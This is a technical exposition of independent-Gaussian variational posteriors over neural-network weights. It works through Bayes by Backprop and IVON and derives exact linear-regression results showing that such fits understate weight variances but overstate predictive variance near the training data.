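# Independent Gaussian posteriors over neural-network weights: what they miss about weight degeneracy and epistemic uncertainty

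## Independent Gaussians over weights and how they are fitted

A neural network is a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Training usually means searching for one good setting of the weights, but a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over them. Many settings may fit the training data about equally well and still disagree elsewhere, and the spread of their predictions at a new input measures the uncertainty that remains there after training on the data. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of useful size, so practitioners fit a simpler one. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with its own mean and standard deviation.

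### The weight posterior and its predictions

Our example is a network that predicts a city's electricity demand from the outdoor temperature. It has one input, 50 hidden units that each apply the tanh function, and one output that adds up their contributions. Counting the constant offsets, it has 151 weights. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ holds $N = 100$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ of temperature and demand. We write $w$ for the list of all weights and $f_w(x)$ for the network's output.

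The prior $p(w)$ expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive; a common choice is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed demands if $w$ were the right weights. If demand scatters around the network's output with noise variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(y_n;\, f_w(x_n),\, \sigma^2\big).$$

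Bayes' theorem combines the two into the weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the data:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator, known as the evidence or marginal likelihood, is an integral over all 151 weights with no closed form, and this is where exact inference stops. With the posterior in hand, prediction at a new input $x_*$ would be an average over it:

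$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) compares this average to an ensemble of infinitely many networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability.

The law of total variance splits the variance of the new observation into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_* \mid w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y_* \mid w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(f_w(x_*)\big).$$

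The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is noise that would remain even if the weights were known exactly. The epistemic part comes from not knowing the weights, and "predictive variance" here means only this part. Suppose that on a day colder than any in the data, networks that predict 900 megawatts have half the posterior probability and networks that predict 1,100 have the other half, while the noise has a standard deviation of 50. The predictive variance is then $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and the noise adds $50^2 = 2{,}500$, for a total standard deviation of about 112 megawatts. More cold days in the training set would shrink the predictive variance but not the noise.

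For linear regression, the split has an exact form. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) gives the variance of a new observation as $\phi(x_*)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x_*) + \sigma^2$, where $\phi(x_*)$ is a vector of features and $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance matrix over the weights. This variance therefore depends on every entry of $\Sigma$, including the covariances between different weights.

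### Inference as optimisation

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. It picks a tractable family of distributions and looks for the member $q$ closest to the weight posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w)\big].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. Because the average is taken over $q$, the penalty is large where $q$ puts probability on weights that are nearly impossible under $p$, and small where $q$ misses weights that are plausible under $p$.

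The divergence to the weight posterior contains the unknown evidence, but Bayes' theorem isolates it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) - \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) \Big\}.$$

The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the prior. As Ober notes, the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ is the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior. Since $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO lowers this divergence. For the same model and data, the family with the higher ELBO therefore fits the posterior more closely, but how closely in absolute terms is unknown because the log evidence is unknown.

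The mean-field Gaussian family consists of all products of one-weight Gaussians,

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, \mu_i,\, s_i^2),$$

and against a standard Gaussian prior its KL term needs no sampling. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, write it as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \big(\mu_i^2 + s_i^2 - 1 - \log s_i^2\big).$$

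A weight whose posterior equals the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds nothing to the KL penalty. A weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), and each further tenfold reduction in standard deviation adds about another 2.3. Narrowing the posterior improves the objective only if the expected log-likelihood rises by more than the penalty does. The $\mu_i^2$ part of the penalty is ordinary weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that most training already uses.

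Much of the family's appeal is that it needs only two numbers per weight, or 302 for the electricity network. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would need 151 means and 11,476 variances and covariances. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 25.6 million weights, independent Gaussians need 51 million numbers, while a full-covariance Gaussian would need more than $3 \times 10^{14}$.

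### One training step

The expected log-likelihood still has no closed form, and it is an average over the distribution whose parameters we need to adjust. Blundell and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, handles this by drawing noise from a fixed distribution, then scaling and shifting it to produce the weights. Ordinary backpropagation, which computes how the loss changes with each weight, can then also compute how it changes with each mean and standard deviation. With a standard Gaussian prior and $B$ minibatches per pass through the data, one step goes as follows.

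1. Draw $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set $w_i = \mu_i + s_i \varepsilon_i$, where $s_i = \log(1 + e^{\rho_i})$. The optimiser adjusts $\rho_i$, which may take any value, and $s_i$ stays positive.
3. Run the minibatch through the network with these weights and compute the loss $\frac{1}{B}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w)) - \sum_{n \in \text{batch}} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)$.
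4. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the second term with respect to $w_i$. The gradient for $\mu_i$ is $g_i + \mu_i / B$. The gradient for $s_i$ is $g_i \varepsilon_i + (s_i - 1/s_i)/B$, and multiplying it by $1/(1 + e^{-\rho_i})$ converts it into the gradient for $\rho_i$.
5. Subtract the learning rate times these gradients from $\mu_i$ and $\rho_i$.

The KL term applies once to the whole dataset, so the factor $1/B$ gives each minibatch an equal share of it. Ober gives an equivalent form that keeps the full KL term and multiplies the minibatch log-likelihood by $N$ over the batch size. Most deep-learning code averages the loss over examples, and such code must divide the KL term by $N$. The shares can differ between minibatches as long as they sum to one over a pass through the data. Blundell and colleagues got good results with a schedule that gives about half of the KL term to the first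 minibatch, a quarter to the next, and so on.

A single weight shows the arithmetic. Let the model be $y = wx$ plus noise of variance 1, with 100 examples in ten minibatches, and let every minibatch have $\sum x^2 = 10$ and $\sum xy = 10$, so that the data favour $w = 1$. Start from $\mu = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, which corresponds to $\rho = -2.252$. Suppose the draw is $\varepsilon = 1.2$. Then:

- The sampled weight is $w = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.2 = 0.62$.
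- The data gradient is $g = 10 \times 0.62 - 10 = -3.8$.
- The gradient for $\mu$ is $-3.8 + 0.5/10 = -3.75$.
- The gradient for $s$ is $-3.8 \times 1.2 + (0.1 - 10)/10 = -5.55$, and for $\rho$ it is $-5.55 \times 0.0952 = -0.528$.

With a learning rate of 0.01, $\mu$ rises to 0.5375 and $\rho$ to $-2.247$, which puts $s$ at 0.1005.

The mean moved in the right direction, but the standard deviation moved almost at random. If the draw had been $\varepsilon = -1.2$, the gradient for $s$ would have been $+6.45$, whereas its average over all possible draws is 0.01. The exact posterior in this model has mean 0.990 and standard deviation 0.0995, so $s$ was already nearly right, but the one-sample gradient was still large. This noise averages out slowly over repeated steps. In the same example, if the code accidentally multiplies the KL term by 100, the optimum shifts to a mean of 0.5 and a standard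 deviation of 0.71.

To make a prediction, one draws $S$ weight vectors from the fitted $q$ and runs the network once with each. The average of the outputs (class probabilities, for a classifier) is the prediction, and their variance estimates the predictive variance. For regression, one adds $\sigma^2$ to this variance. Running the network once with the weights set to their means takes less compute and is often about as accurate, but it gives no predictive variance.

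### Prior scale, starting spread and number of samples

The effect of a prior standard deviation of 1 depends on how the network is scaled. Coker and colleagues divide each hidden layer's weighted sum by the square root of the layer's width, which keeps the prior variance of the output steady as the network widens. Without that division, each of the electricity network's 50 hidden units would contribute its full variance to the output, and a comparable prior on the output weights would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{50}$, about 0.14.

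Blundell and colleagues preferred a mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians, a narrow one that holds most weights near zero and a wide one that lets a few grow large. The KL term for this mixture has no closed form, so they estimated it from the same weight draws. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still teaches this method and lists default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. Researchers disagree about whether to learn the prior's scale during training. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, Graves (2011) resets the prior to its best value after every update. Blundell and colleagues found that learning the scale made results worse, because a prior has few parameters and so adapts quickly to the poor weights of early training, then keeps the weights near those values. They chose the scale by cross-validation instead.

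Training won't get going if the initial standard deviations are too large, because the noise in the weights swamps the signal passing through the layers. Graves started all standard deviations at 0.075 in a speech network of 139,536 weights. Larger networks generally need smaller values, and figures for one appear below.

One weight sample per training step is usually enough. Graves found this for large datasets, though more samples sometimes helped substantially. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) uses one sample per gradient step in every experiment and eight for predictions on validation data. Estimating the variance of the predictions takes more samples. For roughly Gaussian outputs, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $S$ draws is $\sqrt{2/(S-1)}$, which is 47% with ten draws, 18% with 64, and 10% with 200.

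### From description lengths to IVON

The idea predates the algorithm. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* considered how many bits a sender needs to transmit a network's weights and its errors on the training data. A noisier weight takes fewer bits to send, but the errors then take more. The number of bits for each weight is the KL divergence between its Gaussian and the prior, so the total is the negative ELBO under another name. Hinton and van Camp used independent weights so that each needed only a mean and a variance. Their exact derivatives covered networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs.

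Graves estimated derivatives by sampling instead of computing them exactly, which made the method usable with almost any network. On the TIMIT speech corpus, independent Gaussians with learned variances cut the phoneme error rate to 23.8%, from 27.1% for ordinary maximum-likelihood training, but training took 384 passes through the data instead of 44. His gradient for the variances replaced second derivatives with squared first derivatives, which is exact only when the network models the data perfectly. Four years later, Bayes by Backprop removed that bias and allowed non-Gaussian priors. On handwritten digits it performed about as well as dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches units off.

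Neither version scaled well to larger networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list explanations people had given, including noisy gradients, poor priors and a limit inherent in the approach. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) blames ordinary deep-learning optimisers, which do poorly on the variational objective and so led people to conclude that the objective was inferior. The remedy was the natural gradient, which measures a step by how far the distribution moves rather than how far $\mu$ and $\rho$ move.

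Shen and colleagues turned it into an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). IVON fits the same mean-field Gaussian family. Instead of adjusting $s_i$ directly, it tracks an estimate $h_i$ of the loss's curvature along each weight and sets

$$s_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{eff}}\,(h_i + \delta)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay, which plays the part of the prior, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective sample size, normally the number of training examples. Where the loss bends sharply the Gaussian is narrow, and where the loss is flat it is wide. Each step draws weights $w$ from $q$, computes the average minibatch gradient $\hat g_i$ and forms the curvature estimate

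$$\hat h_i = \hat g_i \, \frac{w_i - \mu_i}{s_i^2}.$$

Each step updates $h_i$, a running average of $\hat h_i$ with a small correction that keeps $h_i$ positive. The mean $\mu_i$ then moves by the learning rate times $(\bar g_i + \delta \mu_i)/(h_i + \delta)$, where $\bar g_i$ is a running average of the gradients.

In the one-weight example, the average gradient per example was $-0.38$ and $(w - \mu)/s^2$ was 12, so $\hat h = -4.56$, while the true curvature is 1. The opposite draw gives $+7.44$. Single estimates are as noisy as before, but IVON averages them over roughly 100,000 steps, because the recommended setting retains a fraction $1 - 10^{-5}$ of the old value at each step. Once $h$ settles at 1, the formula gives the exact answer, $1/\sqrt{101} = 0.0995$, with $\delta = 1/100$ for a unit prior spread over 100 examples. The update resembles that of Adam, the most widely used optimiser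 in deep learning, which also stores one scale number per weight, so in principle storing the variances needs no more memory than Adam.

The starting value of $h$ fixes the initial spread, and a poor choice can reduce accuracy or worsen calibration. Shen and colleagues varied it for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 9.9% at 0.001, which is chance level for ten classes, and 86.7% at 0.01. It peaked at 92.7% at 0.5 and was 92.3% at 5, but with worse calibration. If $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of training images, 50,000, and weight decay is ignored, those starting values correspond to standard deviations of about 0.14, 0.045, 0.006 and 0.002. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) suggests keeping a small starting value stable by pairing it with a large $N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting $N_{\text{eff}}$ above the true sample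 size narrows the whole distribution and produces a cold posterior.

### Results on large networks

Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. At 773 million weights, validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, the standard variant of Adam for such models. At 125 million weights, it was 17.9 with IVON and 18.1 with AdamW. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs, a ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON, 75.2% with AdamW and 76.6% with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

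The CIFAR-10 comparison is more informative about independent Gaussian posteriors as a family, because Bayes by Backprop and IVON fit the same kind of posterior to the same network. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.86 | 0.040 | 0.288 |
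| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09 | 0.053 | 0.289 |
| IVON, 64 samples | 92.71 | 0.008 | 0.219 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.57 | 0.014 | 0.198 |
| Mixture of five IVON posteriors | 94.37 | 0.029 | 0.179 |

Bayes by Backprop does worse than using no posterior, while IVON does clearly better, so the poor reputation of independent Gaussians was at least partly due to poor optimisation. Five separately trained networks still beat one Gaussian on accuracy and log-likelihood, but they take five times as much compute to train.

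On ImageNet, IVON's posterior means alone reach 77.3% accuracy, and averaging 64 sampled networks adds less than 0.2 points, so most of IVON's accuracy gain must come from training under weight noise. The means alone are barely better calibrated than SGD (an ECE of 0.035 against 0.038), but averaging lowers the ECE to 0.022. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) give a mechanism for the accuracy gain in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*. The noise steers training towards flatter regions of the loss than gradient descent finds, and how much flatter depends on the posterior covariance and the number of samples. This is a good reason to use IVON, but it does not show whether the spread of its samples measures epistemic uncertainty.

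Later work has mostly applied IVON to pretrained models. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion weights, on six question-answering datasets. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the posterior covers only the added weights. With ten posterior samples, and with the 10% of added weights that had the highest variance set to zero, IVON reached an average accuracy of 80.7%, against 79.5% for AdamW, and an ECE of 0.101, against 0.187. A LoRA version of Bayes by Backprop was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.054, but less accurate, at 78.4%, so it is still useful when calibration is the priority.

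Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON's samples to diversify the attempts of seven-billion-weight language models at mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. Their best variant raised the average score from 42.99 to 44.04 on one model and from 45.37 to 46.88 on another, relative to a standard method without weight noise. These distributions are hard to interpret as posteriors in the ordinary sense. $N_{\text{eff}}$ was $10^9$ or $10^{10}$ for a training set of about 17,000 problems, and with $10^8$ the best variant collapsed. After the preceding fine-tuning stage, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates had moved more than 10% from their common starting value, so nearly every weight had about the same variance. Some learning of the variances did matter during reinforcement learning, because the score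 fell below the baseline when fixed, equal noise of matched size was used instead.

IVON increases training time modestly. Shen and colleagues measured 23% more training time than AdamW for the 125-million-weight GPT-2 and 19% more for the 355-million-weight version. They also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) reports only 0.8% to 4.2% extra time for models that answer questions about images. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) tested a correction that reduces gradient noise in GPT-2 pretraining. Perplexity improved each time the correction was turned on, but tripling the batch size gives about the same gain for the same compute.

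Evidence on uncertainty away from the training data is less favourable. Shen and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network trained with IVON separates familiar images from photographs of house numbers slightly better than one trained with Bayes by Backprop. The IVON network has an 89% chance of being more uncertain about a random house-number image than about a random familiar one, compared with 87% for Bayes by Backprop. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025), an independent test on a harder problem, compared both methods with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampler that approximates the true posterior without assuming a Gaussian. IVON easily flagged optical images as foreign, but it was less reliable than Bayes by Backprop at flagging radio galaxies from a different survey, a subtler shift that astronomers are more likely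 to meet. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most reliable at this. *VIKING* (2025), which proposes a rival posterior, also describes IVON's fit as good but its samples as uninformative about uncertainty.

Small networks can be harder to fit with IVON than large ones. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds for a network with 83 weights trained on 200 data points, even after an exhaustive search over its settings. On a seed where it converged, it predicted better outside the range of the data than the competing method, with a negative log-likelihood of $-0.40$ against 0.54. Running several seeds is therefore a good idea when fitting a toy problem to build intuition.

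No optimiser can recover a covariance that the approximating family leaves out. In the electricity network, a slightly larger output weight on one hidden unit can offset a slightly smaller one on a similar unit, so the demand curve hardly changes. Exchanging two hidden units along with their connections leaves the curve exactly the same, so each peak of the weight posterior can have up to $50!$ identical copies, following the count in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024). The true posterior includes these relations between weights, but a product of independent Gaussians has no parameters for them.

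## Predicting the error in a model with an exact answer

Bayesian linear regression models the output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise. The weight posterior and the best independent Gaussian fit to it both have exact formulas, so comparing them gives the fit's error at any input, without sampling noise or optimisation problems. The model is closely related to a neural network, because freezing the electricity network's hidden units leaves a linear regression on their 50 outputs.

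### The best independent fit

Let the model have $P$ weights, each with prior variance $1/\alpha$, and stack the $N$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. The inverse of the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ is the precision matrix,

$$\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X + \alpha I.$$

A direction with high precision has low variance. The data contribute the first term and the prior contributes the second. If the posterior mean is $m$, the KL divergence from a mean-field Gaussian to the posterior is, up to a constant,

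$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - m)^\top \Lambda\, (\mu - m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(\Lambda_{ii}\, s_i^2 - \log s_i^2\big).$$

The first term vanishes at $\mu = m$, so the fitted means are exact. The second term contains only the diagonal of $\Lambda$, because independent weights have no covariances for the other entries to multiply. That lets one minimise over each variance separately. Setting the derivative $\Lambda_{ii} - 1/s_i^2$ to zero gives

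$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{ii}}.$$

*Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* describes this fit as matching the true means and precisions. Turner and Sahani (2011) also give the result in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*.

The quantity $1/\Lambda_{ii}$ is the variance that weight $i$ would have if all the other weights were known exactly. Its true variance, $\Sigma_{ii}$, also includes the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the others. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, express the difference through averages. Let $v_q$ be the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ (the axes of the posterior's ellipsoid) and $d_q$ the true variances along them. Then

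$$\frac{1}{s_i^2} = \sum_q \frac{v_{qi}^2}{d_q}, \qquad \Sigma_{ii} = \sum_q v_{qi}^2\, d_q, \qquad \sum_q v_{qi}^2 = 1.$$

The fitted variance of each network weight is a weighted harmonic mean of the $d_q$, and the true variance is their arithmetic mean with the same weighting. A harmonic mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the fitted variance never exceeds the true variance. A harmonic mean also stays close to its smallest values, so a single well-determined direction can lower the fitted variance of every network weight that contributes to it.

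### Two weights that do the same job

Suppose two hidden units respond to temperature in exactly the same way. Predictions then depend only on the sum of their output weights, and no amount of data can determine the difference. Take 50 observations at which both units output 1, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1. The precision matrix is

$$\Lambda = I + 50\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 51 & 50 \\ 50 & 51 \end{pmatrix},$$

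where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. Each fitted variance is $1/51$.

| Direction | True variance | Fitted variance | Fitted / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1/101 = 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 1.98 |
| Difference, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0.0196 | 1/51 |
| One weight alone | 51/101 = 0.505 | 0.0196 | about 1/26 |

The fitted variance is about twice the true posterior variance along the sum of the weights, which the data determine, and 51 times too small along the difference, which the data leave open. The true posterior is a thin ridge on which the two weights have a correlation of $-0.98$. An independent Gaussian cannot tilt to follow the ridge, and with equal variances its contours are circles. A circle large enough to cover the ridge's length would put most of its probability off the ridge, making the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ large. The best fit is therefore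 a circle only a little wider than the ridge.

*Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models* (2023) proposes measuring this kind of error by the smallest ratio of fitted to true variance over all linear combinations of the weights, which is $1/51$ here. This measure detects overconfidence well, but it doesn't show that the fitted posterior is too wide along the sum of the weights. Detecting that also requires the largest ratio.

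*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) proves that an independent fit to a correlated distribution can match at most one of three quantities: the variances of the weights, their precisions, or the generalised variance. The generalised variance is the determinant of the covariance matrix and measures the volume that the distribution fills. The theorem holds however the fit is chosen. For Gaussians, the paper also shows which divergence leads to which match. In the two-weight example, the choices of variance are as follows.

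| What the fit matches | Divergence that produces it | Variance of each weight | Fitted / true, sum | Fitted / true, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precisions | $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$, the usual one | 0.0196 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| Generalised variance | a Rényi divergence, between the two KLs | 0.0995 | 10.0 | 0.10 |
| Variances | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ | 0.505 | 51 | 0.505 |

Correcting the variance of each weight makes predictions near the training data much worse. Of these three, ordinary variational inference gives the best predictions there, even though it describes the individual weights least accurately.

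### Spreading the same information over more weights

Now let $P$ identical units share the job, and hold the total precision that the data supply fixed at 100:

$$\Lambda = I + \frac{100}{P}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top.$$

The example above is the case $P = 2$. For any $P$, the true variance is $1/101$ along the data direction $\mathbf{1}/\sqrt{P}$ and 1 along each of the other $P - 1$ directions. The fitted variance is $s^2 = P/(P + 100)$ in every direction.

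| Number of weights | Fitted variance | Fitted / true, data direction | Fitted / true, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.138 | 13.9 | 0.138 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 50.5 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 | 0.911 | 92.0 | 0.911 |

At 1,024 weights, the fit has the right mean, but its variance in the data direction is 0.91, close to the prior variance of 1 and far above the exact posterior variance of 0.0099.

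The KL divergence explains why the optimum is there. An independent fit with the exact means and the prior's variance of 1 for every weight has a divergence of 47.7 nats from the posterior. The best independent fit lowers this to 45.4. To get the correct variance in the data direction, an independent fit would have to narrow all 1,024 weights to a variance of $1/101$. It would then be far too narrow in the other 1,023 directions, and the divergence would rise to about 1,850 nats. The objective counts every direction in weight space, including those that never affect a prediction on the training data, and the penalty for being too narrow in those directions outweighs the gain from matching the variance in the one that does.

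These figures depend on how the inputs scale. Holding the total precision fixed means that each unit's output shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{P}$, much as Coker and colleagues divide by the square root of a layer's width. Odgers and colleagues state a limit of this kind in their Proposition 5.1, where the fitted predictive variance returns to its prior value as $P$ grows. But their setup uses inputs $x = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}$ with the same variance of $\varepsilon$ for every $P$, so the total precision grows with $P$. With the 50 observations of the two-weight example, the precision matrix is $I + 50\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ at every size, and the fitted variance stays at $1/51$ instead of returning to the prior.

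The proof of the proposition keeps the true variance in the data direction constant as $P$ grows, so its conclusion holds only if the total precision stays fixed or grows more slowly than $P$. The relative error is severe under either scaling. With unshrunk inputs and 1,024 weights, the true variance in the data direction is $1/51{,}201$, and the fitted variance is about 1,000 times too large.

### Too narrow in the weights, too wide on the training data

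The same pattern holds for any training inputs, and the proofs are short. Write $\hat\Sigma$ for the diagonal matrix of fitted variances, and let

$$R(x) = \frac{x^\top \hat\Sigma\, x}{x^\top \Sigma\, x}$$

be the ratio of fitted to true predictive variance at an input $x$. Odgers and colleagues first show that this ratio averages exactly 1 over the eigenvectors of the true posterior. Since $s_i^2 = 1/\Lambda_{ii}$, each product $\Lambda_{ii} s_i^2$ is 1, and so the trace of $\Lambda\hat\Sigma$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is $P$. Computed along the eigenvectors instead, the same trace is the sum of the ratios $R(v_q)$. Excess width in one direction must therefore balance missing width in others. With 1,024 weights, one direction at 92 offsets 1,023 directions at 0.911.

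Their main theorem is about the inputs that matter most in practice. For any matrix $A$, the average of $x^\top A x$ over the training inputs is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top X A\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big((\Lambda - \alpha I)A\big).$$

Putting in the true and the fitted covariance gives the two average predictive variances:

$$\text{exact: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(P - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big), \qquad \text{fitted: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big(P - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma\big).$$

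Every fitted weight variance is at most the true one, so the second formula subtracts less. Underestimating the weight variances therefore makes the average predictive variance on the training inputs at least as large as the exact value. In the two-weight example, it is 0.039 for the fit and 0.020 for the exact posterior.

The theorem also covers test inputs that have the same second moments as the training inputs, but it holds only on average, and the fit can still be too narrow at a particular training input. The proof assumes one prior variance for all weights, but it also works if each weight has its own, because every term of the trace shrinks separately. When the features are uncorrelated, $\Lambda$ is diagonal and the independent fit is exact.

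The difference between the two averages is $\sigma^2\alpha(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma)/N$, and the prior limits $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ to $P/\alpha$, so the excess is at most $\sigma^2 P/N$. With 10 weights and 1,000 observations, the excess is at most 1% of the noise variance, which is negligible. It becomes a serious concern when there are about as many weights as observations, or more, as is normal in deep learning.

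A second result is that, if all weights share a prior variance, the fit is never too narrow along the first principal component of the training inputs, the direction in which they vary most. The true posterior has its smallest variance there, and the fitted variances are harmonic means, which cannot fall below the smallest value being averaged. For test inputs spread evenly over all directions, however, the fit's average predictive variance is too small. This average is proportional to the trace of the posterior covariance, which is 0.039 for the two-weight fit and 1.01 for the exact posterior.

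### What the older account gets right

For many years, researchers usually described mean-field fits as overconfident. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) gives the most complete statement of this for Gaussians. It proves that an independent fit to a correlated Gaussian never overestimates the variance of any component, always underestimates at least one, and underestimates the entropy, which measures the distribution's overall spread. The linear-regression results depend on these facts. They also show that a prediction's variance can be too large even when every weight's variance is too small, because a prediction combines many weights.

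Another result from Margossian and Saul implies that a small gap per weight between the ELBO and the log evidence is no evidence that a fit's variances are right. For a Gaussian target, this gap is the remaining KL divergence, and it equals the amount by which the best fit's entropy falls short of the target's. The fit's narrower variances lower its entropy, but dropping the correlations raises it by nearly as much. For 64 weights in which every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give fitted variances of about a tenth of the true ones, yet the KL divergence is only 2.7 nats, or 0.04 per weight. As the number of weights grows, the gap per weight goes to zero while the variances stay a factor of ten too small.

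The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because their weight posteriors are not Gaussian. Margossian and Saul fitted independent Gaussians to five posteriors from applied statistics and compared the variances with those from 16,000 draws of a Markov chain sampler. On average the fits were too narrow in every model, but some variances were too large, notably in a hierarchical model of test coaching in eight schools. They also tried a target that was a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians. The fit collapsed onto one of them, and a fit that does this can miss an arbitrarily large share of the variance. The linear results don't cover this second kind of failure, because the posterior of a linear model with Gaussian noise has only one peak.

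### Lowering the temperature

If the predictive variance is too large near the training data, an obvious remedy is to shrink the whole posterior. Two versions of this are in use, and Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, separates them clearly. A cold posterior raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ below 1. A tempered posterior raises only the likelihood:

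$$p_{\text{cold}}(w) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad p_{\text{tempered}}(w) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w).$$

In variational training, multiplying the KL term by $T$ produces a tempered posterior. With a Gaussian prior, tempered and cold posteriors are interchangeable, since a tempered posterior with prior variance $\tau^2$ equals a cold posterior with prior variance $\tau^2/T$. They differ if $T$ changes and the prior stays fixed. In linear regression, cooling then multiplies every fitted variance by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged, while tempering also moves the means towards the least-squares solution. Odgers and colleagues prefer cooling because they want to match the exact posterior's predictions and the uncooled means are already right.

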